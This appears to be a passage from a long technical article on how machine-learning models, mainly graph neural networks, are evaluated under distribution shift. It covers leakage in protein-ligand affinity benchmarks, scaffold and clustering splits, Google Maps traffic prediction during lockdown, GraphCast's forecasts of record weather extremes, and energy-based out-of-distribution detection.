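For example, the test complex 4F2W and the training complex 4WKB have a TM score of 0.99, identical ligands and a ligand distance of 0.33 Å. Adding the ligand similarity (1) to one minus the distance (0.67) gives 1.67. Their pK values differ by only 0.27, so a model that has memorized 4WKB can predict the affinity of 4F2W without having learned anything about binding.

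Graber and colleagues found nearly 600 such pairs, involving 49% of the test complexes. Comparing amino-acid sequences, a common way to find related proteins, would have missed some of them. One pair of proteins shared only 53% of their sequence but had the same pocket and ligand.

PDBbind CleanSplit leaves out 711 training complexes that were too similar to a test complex or had almost the same ligand with a similar pK. It then drops another 1,451 that were near-copies of other training complexes, leaving about 16,500. Because of the pK condition, close relatives of a test complex stay in the training data if their pK differs by more than 1, and a model that copies its answers from them will be wrong. The cleaned test may therefore penalise memorisation slightly more than it would if the training data contained no relatives.

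### Scores after cleaning

As a baseline, Graber and colleagues wrote a lookup program that uses no machine learning and averages the pK values of the five training complexes most similar to a test complex. They also retrained Pafnucy, an older model that is not a GNN, and GenScore, a graph-based one. They had hoped to retrain more of the leading models, but missing code, instructions or data prevented it.

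The table gives root-mean-square errors on CASF-2016 in pK units. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large mistakes more weight than the mean absolute error does. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise in a perfect straight line with the true values and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

| Method | Error, trained on PDBbind | Error, trained on CleanSplit | Correlation, trained on CleanSplit |
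|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 | 0.653 |
| Lookup by similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 | 0.625 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 | 0.746 |
| GenScore | – | 1.362 | 0.780 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 | 0.803 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 | – |

Trained on all of PDBbind, Pafnucy had the lowest error of any published model tested on the full CASF-2016 set. After the data was cleaned, its typical error grew from a factor of about 11 in concentration to a factor of about 30. GEMS lost much less accuracy. But Graber and colleagues redesigned GEMS after its first version did badly on the cleaned data, while Pafnucy and GenScore kept settings developed for the original data. Part of GEMS's lead may therefore come from the extra tuning.

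The lookup program's correlation fell only from 0.716 to 0.653, so even the cleaned test rewards resemblance to some extent.

About half of the test complexes (144 of 285) had no close match in PDBbind even before the cleaning. GEMS trained on all of PDBbind had an error of 1.483 on these and 1.223 on the whole test set, which implies an error of about 0.9 on the complexes that did have a match. Training on CleanSplit instead reduced the error on the 144 to 1.367, despite using 12% fewer training examples. Training on near-copies had led the model to memorise, which made it worse on new complexes.

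CASF scores also misled developers who were choosing between models. The supplement to *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* reports that some versions of GEMS with mediocre scores on held-out parts of PDBbind had the lowest CASF errors, down to 1.15. Those versions used little dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. Developers who picked the model with the best CASF score would have tended to pick the one that memorised most. With CleanSplit, the same version scored best on both the held-out data and CASF.

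An earlier cleaned version of the database, *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), led to similar results. *HonestAffinity* (2026) puts the drop in correlation there at 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models. The LIT-PCBA benchmark has the same weakness as CASF. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025), a lookup method with no learned weights matched leading three-dimensional models at picking out active molecules.

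### Whether the models use the protein

A model that has learned how molecules bind should do much worse without the protein. Graber and colleagues deleted all the protein nodes and retrained GEMS on the ligands alone. When trained on the original data, it had an error of 1.424, lower than that of several published models that use the whole complex. When trained on CleanSplit, it had an error of 1.572.

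They conclude that GEMS trained on CleanSplit relies on a genuine understanding of how proteins and ligands interact. The results support a weaker claim, because adding the protein reduced the error by about 14% with the original data and 17% with CleanSplit, so the model's use of the protein grew only slightly. A model given only the ligand still had a lower error than looking up similar complexes. Larger ligands tend to bind more strongly, and a model can learn this without any information about the protein.

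A model can also score well using only the protein. *Redefining the Task of Bioactivity Prediction* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model given only the pocket could do about as well as models given both the pocket and the ligand. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) tested a random forest that received only the protein, on 18,759 complexes from PDBbind. Such a model gives every ligand of a protein the same score, yet its correlation with the true values was still about 0.64 on a random split, because some protein families bind their known ligands more strongly than others. The correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33 when the split held out whole families of related proteins.

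### Proteins with few known relatives

CleanSplit removes near-copies but keeps more distant relatives of the test proteins. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which Graber also worked on, set a harder test by removing every complex with a given type of pocket from the training data and testing on those complexes. Across seven types of pocket, GEMS's correlation averaged 0.470 (range 0.236 to 0.717), compared with 0.815 on CASF. Some of this drop comes from the measure, because each test contains only one type of pocket, so a model can't raise its correlation by learning which kinds of protein bind strongly.

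Briefly retraining GEMS on 25 complexes of the new type raised the average correlation to 0.537. The correlation rose from 0.236 to 0.620 on the worst type but fell slightly on four of the other six. The 50 extra alloys in the crystal study were a more reliable fix.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found the same dependence on familiar proteins in newer models that are not ordinary GNNs. Nesso-1 and Boltz-2 predict both the joint structure of a protein and a ligand and how strongly they bind. Nesso-1's correlation was 0.45 higher for protein families with more than 300 complexes in PDBbind than for proteins with no relatives there. The comparison used only complexes with a pK between 4.5 and 8, because a wider range would raise the correlation by itself. A random forest trained without the test family showed no such rise, and it beat Nesso-1 on families with five complexes or fewer, with a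 correlation of 0.411 against 0.324. Well-studied families may differ from others in more than their number of structures, so this does not prove that Nesso-1 memorised them.

Another test used 643 new molecules and a single viral protein, which had only two related structures in the public database. Ranking the molecules by weight gave a rank correlation of 0.469 with the true order, compared with 0.486 for Nesso-1 and 0.395 for Boltz-2. One protein is a small sample, but the models added little here over a baseline that takes almost no computation.

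### Random and scaffold splits

Many molecular datasets contain no protein, only molecules and a label such as "toxic". For these, the usual alternative to a random split is a scaffold split, which puts all molecules with the same core of rings and connecting chains on the same side of the split. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) and *WILDS* (2020) compared the two splits on GNNs. *DrugOOD* (2022) compared results on test molecules from familiar groups with results on molecules from new scaffolds or new assays (laboratory tests).

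The table gives their results with ordinary training, out of 100. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 50.

| Task | Measure | Random split or familiar groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops HIV from replicating, new scaffolds | AUC | 82.7 | 77.1 |
| Toxicity, new scaffolds | AUC | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Activity in many assays, new scaffolds | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
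| DrugOOD, new scaffolds | AUC | 87.2 | 69.5 |
| DrugOOD, new assays | AUC | 89.6 | 72.0 |

The name "scaffold split" covers more than one procedure. The strict version puts the rarest scaffolds in the test set. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) points out that a "balanced" version, which assigns scaffolds at random, often gives scores 5% higher and sometimes 20%. It also identifies a paper that reported scaffold splits but used random ones in its code. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the code is available.

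Even a strict scaffold split can be too easy a test. Benzene and pyridine are six-atom rings that differ only in that pyridine has a nitrogen in place of one carbon. A scaffold split treats them as unrelated, so it can put a molecule built on benzene in the training set and a nearly identical one built on pyridine in the test set. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2025) gives the example of vorinostat and pyroxamide, which have different scaffolds but block the same enzyme at nearly the same concentration.

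Guo and colleagues measured the problem on 33,118 molecules that the US National Cancer Institute had tested on cancer cells. For each test molecule, they found the most similar training molecule and averaged the Tanimoto scores:

- 0.717 with a random split
- 0.625 with a scaffold split
- 0.417 with Butina clustering, which groups molecules with similar fragments
- 0.375 with clusters from UMAP, the mapping method that separated the failed alloys from the training crystals

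The harder split also changed which model looked best. For one breast cancer cell line, Guo and colleagues counted how many of each model's top 100 molecules were active. With a random split, the count was 97 for a random forest and 94 for GEM, a GNN pretrained on 20 million molecules. With the UMAP split, it was 43 for the random forest and 67 for GEM. Both splits tested every molecule once, so a change in the share of active molecules cannot explain the difference.

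Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, tested models on the scaffold groups with the most unusual chemical properties and the fewest similar molecules, which they kept out of training. Across six tasks, such as predicting whether a drug reaches the brain, a plain neural network's error was a median of 87% higher than on a scaffold split of the same size. On the brain task, its AUC fell from 87.9 to 40.9, which is worse than guessing, while a message-passing GNN's fell from 88.8 to 65.9. The split was designed as a worst case, but two earlier methods for making difficult splits, Lo-Hi and DataSAIL, each produced a harder test on one task.

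### New molecules, new proteins or both

A scaffold split tests a binding model on new molecules but not on new proteins. In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on 718,800 molecule-protein pairs, using four kinds of split. On the final test data, the average error in pK was 0.99 for new scaffolds and 0.95 for new clusters of molecules, but 1.35 for new groups of proteins and 1.37 when both partners were new. The models did only slightly better on new proteins than always guessing the average, which would give an error of about 1.5 because the dataset's pK values have a standard deviation of 1.52.

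The ranking of the models changed too. Of the 66 pairs of models, 7 swapped places between the two splits by molecule, but 51 swapped between the scaffold split and the split where both the molecule and the protein were new. One model that used a GCN for the molecule ranked near the bottom on the first three splits and first on the last. A team that chose a model by its scaffold-split results would have rejected this one, even if the team planned to work on new molecules and new proteins.

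### Choosing a split for the intended use

Harder splits are not always better, because drug companies often want predictions for molecules similar to ones they already know. In lead optimisation, chemists repeatedly make small changes to a promising molecule and measure the results. Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) argue in *SIMPD*, using project records from the drug company Novartis, that the best test for such work is a temporal split within each project. Random splits give scores that are too high, while splits that keep similar molecules apart give scores that are too low, which may lead a company to reject a model that would have helped.

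Public databases rarely record the order in which a project made its molecules. SIMPD therefore searches for a test set that differs from the training set in the ways that late Novartis molecules differ from early ones. The late molecules, for example, have about three more atoms (not counting hydrogen) and are more similar to each other than to the early ones. On the Novartis projects, scores on these simulated splits generally predicted the score on a true temporal split better than scores on random or similarity-based splits did.

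Landrum and colleagues' argument is compatible with Guo and colleagues' because the two concern different tasks. Guo and colleagues are discussing searches through huge libraries, where most molecules are unlike any in the training data. Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on one project's data is usually no use for such a search.

This does not justify the original CASF scores either. Many of the matched pairs have nearly the same ligand in the same pocket, and a model is not needed to predict a binding strength that a laboratory has already measured. But CleanSplit may be too strict for lead optimisation. It can count two ligands as duplicates when they have a Tanimoto score of only 0.5 and sit 0.6 Å apart in the same pocket, yet chemists in a project compare such related ligands every day. A fair test for lead optimisation would leave out repeated measurements and keep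 the related ligands that were known before the later molecules.

Before choosing a split, a team can measure how similar its intended molecules and proteins are to their nearest training examples, without any binding measurements. It can then pick the split whose test set is about as far from the training set. In Chung and colleagues' split by protein, at least half of the test molecules had the same fragment list as some training molecule, so that split would suit a team looking for new uses for existing drugs. For PDBbind, the *GEMS* (2025) data release includes the similarity of every pair of complexes, so developers can use these values to check a test set instead of recalculating them.

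## Travel times and weather: unusual conditions on an unchanged graph

In traffic and weather models, the graph stays the same, whether it is a road network or a mesh laid over the Earth, and only the values at its nodes change. Developers do not know how unusual next month's conditions will be, so they cannot choose a test set to match, as a drug design team can by picking test molecules about as unfamiliar as the ones it plans to make. They do learn the correct answers quickly, since every journey ends and weather stations record what happened.

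### How Google Maps estimates an arrival time

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the GNN behind the service's arrival times. Each node is a stretch of road, usually 50 to 100 metres long, and links join connected stretches. Google groups about 20 stretches along a common route into a supersegment, which the model treats as one small graph. About a million supersegments cover the most common routes, and simpler models handle other roads.

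Google trains separate models for each region and for departures now and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. Suppose a journey crosses three supersegments and the first takes 8 minutes. The system must then estimate the second one's travel time for a car entering it 8 minutes from now. If the models predict 5 minutes for a car entering now and 6 minutes for one entering in 10 minutes, interpolation gives 5.8 minutes. The car reaches the third supersegment after 13.8 minutes, and the system interpolates again for that time.

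Each stretch has fixed features, such as its length, and two sets of speeds. Live speeds cover the last 34 minutes. Historical speeds are averages over the past 17 weeks for the same time of day and day of the week, and extend to almost an hour after departure.

Lange and Perez (2020), in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks*, report large improvements over Google's previous system, including 51% in Taichung and 43% in Sydney. These figures count how many fewer estimates were wrong by more than a set threshold. The links explain little of the gain, though, because the old system used a linear model for each stretch. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also tested a neural network that received the same stretches without their links. The table gives root-mean-square errors in seconds for supersegments in New York:

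| Method | Departing now | Departing in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Live speeds only | 42.3 | 69.6 |
| Historical speeds only | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| Neural network without links | 37.3 | 46.7 |
| GNN | 36.8 | 46.6 |

The links reduced the error by about 1% at most, though small gains can add up over a long route. Historical speeds matter far more for predictions an hour ahead, and the pandemic made them unreliable.

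### Lockdown traffic

*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reports that traffic worldwide fell by up to 50% when lockdowns began in early 2020. The roads were the same, but the averages of past speeds no longer matched current traffic. Suppose a road's rush-hour speed rises from 20 to 50 km/h. Two weeks later, the 17-week average is (15 × 20 + 2 × 50) / 17 = 23.5 km/h. A four-week average would be 35 km/h, and a two-week average would be 50 km/h.

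For predictions an hour ahead, this is a concept shift. Before the pandemic, a live speed of 50 and a historical speed of 20 for the coming hour meant rush hour had not started yet, so the model should predict slow traffic. During lockdown, the same two speeds meant the road would stay empty.

Lau writes that Google updated its models to give priority to traffic patterns from the last two to four weeks. Averages over fewer weeks are noisier. A 17-week average for Tuesdays at 8 a.m. uses 17 Tuesdays and a two-week average uses two, so random variation in the shorter average is about √(17/2) ≈ 2.9 times as large. The change therefore makes sense only when traffic has really shifted. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues still describe 17-week averages in 2021 and do not mention the change, so it is unclear whether Google altered the GNN's own features or another part of the system.

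Neither Google nor DeepMind published how much accuracy fell. The offline tests used data from January 2020, and for the later live tests Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tried to choose regions where the pandemic had changed traffic least. These choices were reasonable for measuring normal performance, but they don't show the size of the failure. Google could have noticed the drop within hours by comparing predictions with completed journeys. Before release, a test on public holidays would have imitated lockdown on a small scale, because live and historical speeds also differ then.

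*Uncertainty Quantification of Spatiotemporal Travel Demand with Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks* (2023) measured the pandemic's effect on a related task, predicting how many people will travel. The researchers trained GNNs on rail and ride-sharing trips from before the pandemic and applied them to three later periods. Errors were largest under stay-at-home orders and shrank as passengers returned, but the error of the single best guess stayed 10% above its pre-pandemic level. The models' 95% prediction ranges were more reliable, containing the true number about 96% of the time even under stay-at-home orders.

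### Traffic models tested on later years

In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how time affects traffic GNNs. They trained models on a few weeks of road-sensor readings, then tested them on readings from the same sensors in the following weeks and on the same dates in later years. The table shows the mean absolute error for traffic volume in one Californian district and for traffic speed in New York. The LSTM is a neural network for sequences that uses no links.

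| Model | California 2018 | California 2019 | New York 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 23.4 | 24.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| GWNet | 18.5 | 33.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| AGCRN | 19.2 | 45.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| MTGNN | 19.9 | 48.1 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.7 |

Every GNN in the table beat the LSTM in the training year and did worse than it in every later year. The LSTM did better in 2020 than in 2019, perhaps because speeds vary less on emptier roads, so harder-to-predict traffic does not explain the GNNs' larger errors in 2020. The increase in error also varied by place. In another Californian district, GWNet's error rose only from 14.4 to 16.1.

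Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to changed relations between sensors. A new shopping centre, for example, can make two previously unrelated roads busy at the same time. These GNNs learn some or all of their links by fitting a vector to each sensor, and the link between two sensors is stronger when their vectors match more closely. The roads had not changed, but the learned links were out of date because they still reflected the training year.

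The same team's *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024) supports this explanation. Models that combine the real map with learned links, such as GWNet, did better on the following year's data than models that use only learned links. STID, which fits a vector to each sensor but uses no links, also did comparatively well, so the vectors alone are probably not the cause. Across six urban tasks, including bike sharing and pedestrian counts, most of the models did worse than a plain neural network on the following year's data.

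As a remedy, Wang and colleagues learn several sets of links for different times of day and mix them according to current readings. This lowered GWNet's error from 33.2 to 26.0 in the Californian district and from 6.8 to 6.5 in New York in 2020, but the LSTM still did better in both cases. Their largest reported improvement, 57%, cannot be right, because it relies on a root-mean-square error of 23.29 for a model whose mean absolute error is 24.16, and the first can never be smaller than the second.

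The Traffic4cast competition used a similar test. *A Graph-based U-Net Model for Predicting Traffic in unseen Cities* (2022) describes the competition's main task, in which entrants trained models on traffic from 2019 and the organisers scored them on traffic from 2020, during the pandemic. Any company with two years of records can run the same kind of test, and should include a model without links in the comparison.

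### GraphCast's mesh

Numerical weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop. GraphCast, a GNN from Google DeepMind, learns from past weather instead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained it on the years 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model. The input is the weather now and six hours ago at 1,038,240 points, with 227 values at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights. From this, GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as input gives a ten-day forecast in 40 steps.

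One round of message passing carries information from the points to a coarser mesh, 16 rounds run on the mesh, and one more carries the results back to the points. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 triangular faces. Each of six refinements splits every triangle into four and moves the new corners out to the Earth's surface. After k refinements the mesh has 10 × 4ᵏ + 2 nodes and 30 × 4ᵏ links, so the final mesh has 40,962 nodes and 122,880 links.

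GraphCast also keeps the links from every earlier stage, for a total of 163,830, ranging in length from about 110 km to about 7,000 km. The shortest links alone could carry information about 1,800 km in 16 rounds, while the long ones can carry it around the world in a few.

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on years after its training period and compared it with HRES, the high-resolution numerical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast had lower error on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. It was also better at predicting extreme heat (the hottest 2% of temperatures for the place and season) 5 and 10 days ahead, but not 12 hours ahead.

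### Record heat, cold and wind

The hottest 2% of cases are common enough that 39 years of data contain many examples. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, asked what happens beyond the range of those data. Their study first appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined a heat record separately for each grid cell s and calendar month m:

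$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{month } m,\; 1979\text{–}2017} x_{s,t}$$

Here x is the temperature two metres above the ground. If the July record for a cell is 38°C, a reading of 39.2°C in July 2020 counts as a record with a margin of 1.2°C. Cold records use the minimum, and wind records use the maximum wind speed. The limits stay fixed after 2017, so the 2020 reading counts even if 2019 was hotter.

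The 2020 data contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. One heatwave can produce many heat records because it covers many cells for several days. Heat records make up about 0.09% of the roughly 179 million combinations of cell and time, so a model could get every heat record wrong with little effect on its overall score.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast and two transformers, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over all land forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every forecast length. Its lead was largest for short forecasts and smaller beyond five days.

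All three learned models made forecasts that were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. They also predicted too few records. GraphCast underestimated heat records in all regions and seasons. HRES tended to underestimate heat and wind records slightly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

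GraphCast did worse than HRES even though the version that produced the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, which included some values above the 2017 limits. Zhang and colleagues also tested the operational version, which its developers had adjusted on data from 2016 to 2021. It also did worse than HRES, even though that period includes the test year.

### A limit on extrapolation, or a forecast of the average

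Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models cannot extrapolate well and behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. ALIGNN's underestimated energies for unfamiliar alloys would fit a similar explanation. But a model can also underestimate records because training to minimise squared error teaches it to predict the average of the possible outcomes.

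Suppose that, three days ahead, the evidence makes temperatures of 36, 38 and 40°C equally likely. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C. If the temperature then reaches a record 40°C, that forecast is 2°C too low, even though it was the best one possible. Such forecasts will look too cool if they are judged only on days that set heat records.

The error would also grow linearly if the forecasts had no cap. If temperatures and forecasts follow normal distributions and the forecast explains 90% of the variation, it misses on average 10% of the temperature's distance from the mean. The forecast is then on average 1°C too low for a day 10°C above the mean, and 1.5°C too low for a day 15°C above it. The linear growth that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore consistent with both explanations.

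*Turning Up the Heat* (2025) found that GraphCast's forecasts were too cool during heatwaves in the United States in both its training years and its test years. An inability to forecast temperatures above the highest in the training data would not explain the errors in the training years.

However, averaging does not explain why HRES did better on records, because HRES is a single simulation rather than an average. If it were one of the three possible outcomes in the example, chosen at random, its average squared error on the 40°C day would be (16 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 6.7, compared with 4 for the forecast of 38°C. HRES should then do worse on records too. Its lower error suggests that it captures something about these events that GraphCast misses, or that the choice of reference data favoured it. Zhang and colleagues evaluated HRES against its own starting analysis and the standard GraphCast against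 ERA5, but HRES also beat the operational GraphCast when they used the same reference for both.

GraphCast did better on some individual events. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) found that it forecast the February 2021 Texas winter storm more accurately than HRES at many forecast lengths, though every model's forecast was too warm. Zhang and colleagues mention that it also predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well. GraphCast applies the same learned rules at every mesh node, so a value that is new in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in its training data.

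### Newer models and record heat

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that comparing an average with a single simulation is unfair. They compared sets of forecasts instead. Weather services run a numerical model many times from slightly different starting points, and the share of runs above a threshold gives the probability of exceeding it. The newer learned models WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 also produce many possible outcomes. The test used heat on land in 2022, with records defined from 1979 to 2017 for each cell, month and hour.

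| | European Centre's set | Same, with statistical correction | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The learned models' probabilities were also reliable. Records were broken about as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but about one and a half times as often as the uncorrected numerical forecasts predicted.

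Which temperatures count as records depends heavily on the reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their lead and did worse than the numerical set on record probabilities for some hours of the day. Wessel and colleagues therefore also tested against data from 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models again did better, by 7% to 19% on the Brier score.

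These results refute the general claim that learned models must be worse at record heat. They do not cover cold, wind, or GraphCast, which Wessel and colleagues did not test. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models may still have trouble extrapolating. The evidence on records remains thin. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a November 2026 review, found that only a handful of its 73 studies explicitly addressed records.

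### What retraining can catch up with

Lockdown changed traffic suddenly, but the new patterns lasted. Within weeks Google had recorded the new speeds on the same roads many times, so a model that favoured recent data could adjust. Recent data can also help models adjust to slow changes in the weather. Lam and colleagues trained versions of GraphCast on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and more recent data improved the forecasts for 2021.

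A record high temperature by definition exceeds everything in the training data. In a stable climate, each of 40 years is equally likely to have the highest July temperature, so the chance that the fortieth year breaks the record of the previous 39 is 1 in 40. Adding three more years of training data only reduces this to 1 in 43. Global warming makes heat records more frequent, so temperatures will keep exceeding the training range of even a model that is retrained every year.

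Zhang and colleagues suggest training on extreme events from climate simulations, which can include events that have not happened yet. They report that FourCastNet, another learned weather model, predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. The simulations would have to be realistic, because the model would also learn their errors.

The test that exposed GraphCast's weakness needed only archived weather. A developer could train on data from 1979 to 2007, collect the records broken between 2008 and 2017, and plot the forecast error against the margin by which each record was broken. Wessel and colleagues point to a stricter version, in which the developer removes extreme events from the training data, retrains the model and measures how much worse it predicts them. A GraphCast forecast close to the local record should prompt a forecaster to check a numerical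 model, because the true value may well be higher.

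## Noticing a shift when correct answers are not available

A weather service learns within days whether its forecast was right, but a bank may wait months for investigators to confirm a fraud, and a chemist may never make the crystal that a model ranked hundredth. Without correct answers, the people running a deployed model can still check whether a particular input is unlike the training data, so that someone can review that prediction by hand. They can also estimate the model's current overall accuracy to decide whether to keep using it. These two checks can disagree, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input well and get a familiar-looking one wrong.

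### An energy score for each node

Out-of-distribution detection scores inputs by how unfamiliar they look. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GNNSafe, a method for nodes that needs no change to the trained model.

A GNN that classifies nodes produces one number per class, called an output. To turn outputs into probabilities, it raises e to each output and divides by the total, so outputs of 4 and 0 become 98% and 2%. GNNSafe uses the total itself:

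$$E = -\log \sum_{c} e^{h_c}$$

A node's energy is $E = -\log \sum_c e^{h_c}$, where $h_c$ is the network's output for class c. A higher energy suggests a less familiar node. For example, outputs of 4 and 0 give −log(54.6 + 1) = −4.02, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give −log(1.65 + 1.22) = −1.05.

This works because each training step raises the output of the correct class and lowers the others. Once the correct class has the largest output, these changes together lower the node's energy, so nodes like those in training tend to have low energy. Energy also differs from confidence. Outputs of 1 and −3 give the same 98% confidence as outputs of 4 and 0, but their energy is −1.02 rather than −4.02.

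GNNSafe then spreads the energies over the links. In each of two rounds, a node's new energy is half its old energy plus half the average of its neighbours' energies. Suppose three accounts all link to each other, and one has an energy of −4.02 while the others have −1.05. After the first round the energies are −2.54, −1.79 and −1.79, and after the second they are −2.16, −1.98 and −1.98. If the bank flags every account above −2.5, it flags only the two neighbours before spreading and all three accounts afterwards.

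Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming that linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions, even if their classes differ. Relying on this assumption can also hide unfamiliar accounts. If an account scores −1.05 and its two neighbours both score −4.02, two rounds bring its score down to −2.91, and the bank no longer flags it. A new kind of fraudster who deals mostly with ordinary shops could escape detection this way.

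### What GNNSafe detects

The table shows how well each score separates unfamiliar nodes from familiar ones, as AUC out of 100, where guessing gives 50. All the methods used a GCN. The last column is for GNNSafe++, a version that is also shown examples of unfamiliar nodes during training and trained to give them higher energy.

| Unfamiliar nodes | Confidence | Energy, no spreading | GNNSafe | GNNSafe++ |
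|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch users from other language communities | 33.6 | 51.2 | 66.8 | 95.4 |
| Papers published after 2017 (training before 2015) | 63.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 74.8 |
| Cora, with randomly generated links | 70.9 | 71.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Cora, classes left out of training | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Amazon products, with randomly generated links | 98.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

Spreading helped in every row, adding about 16 points on Twitch and on Cora with random links, but less than 2 points where energy alone already scored above 90. The scores are highest on shifts the researchers made artificially. GNNSafe is a weak detector on the papers, whose shift is the closest to ordinary change over time. With the threshold set so that 95% of the familiar papers pass, 87% of the later ones pass too.

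On Twitch, using the model's confidence to detect users from other communities was worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident about them than about the users it had trained on. GNNSafe++ did very well there, but its examples of unfamiliar nodes came from one of the other communities. A company that has such examples already knows roughly what kind of shift to expect.

Later methods address weaknesses in the spreading step. An energy has no lower limit, so one extreme value can distort the scores of neighbouring nodes. For example, a node at −1.05 with neighbours at −1.05 and −40 moves to −10.8 in one round, which makes it look extremely familiar. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, add two terms to the training loss to bound the energies. In tests with artificially altered links, this reduced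 the share of unfamiliar nodes that pass the 95% threshold by 28.4% compared with the best earlier method. *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes DeGEM, another detector, designed for graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes.

### Splits by popularity, locality and density

Wu and colleagues used random graphs to imitate a change in links. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, which Bazhenov and colleagues published before GraphLand, creates more realistic shifts from any single graph. It ranks the nodes by some property of their position, trains on part of one half and tests on the most extreme nodes of the other half. Yandex Research's *Structural distributional shifts for graph datasets* explains when each of its three splits would arise:

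- **Popularity.** A company may label its most important nodes first and later need predictions for obscure ones. The split ranks nodes by PageRank, the share of time that a random walker would spend at each node if it followed links and occasionally jumped to a random one.
- **Locality.** A crawler may collect labels by following links outward from one starting point. The split uses a walker that always jumps back to the same popular node, so the training nodes surround that node and the test nodes are far from it.
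- **Density.** Some parts of a network are more tightly knit than others. The split ranks nodes by the share of their pairs of neighbours that are linked. A node with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if three pairs are linked the value is 0.5. Training uses the highest values.

The popularity split resembles a temporal one. In a large citation network with dated papers, older papers have a higher PageRank because they have had longer to collect citations.

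The researchers measured how much accuracy an ordinary GNN lost on the shifted nodes, and whether its own uncertainty could identify them. The measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the classes share it evenly. These are averages over eight graphs:

| Split | Fall in accuracy | AUC for detecting shifted nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4% | 81.4 |
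| Locality | 13.6% | 85.7 |
| Density | 5.5% | 52.1 |

Shifts in density went almost unnoticed. On four of the five shopping and co-authorship graphs, AUC was between 36 and 44, so the model tended to be more certain about the shifted nodes than about the familiar ones. A likely reason is that standard GNNs cannot count triangles. In a round of message passing, a node with four neighbours receives the same messages whether or not those neighbours are linked to each other.

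Detection was also a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. On CiteSeer, a citation network, accuracy fell by only 0.02% on less popular papers, yet uncertainty could be used to distinguish them with an AUC of 68. An alarm would have led staff to check predictions that were no worse than usual. On Amazon's computer products, accuracy fell by 7.9% on the density split, but the AUC was 44, too low to give a useful warning.

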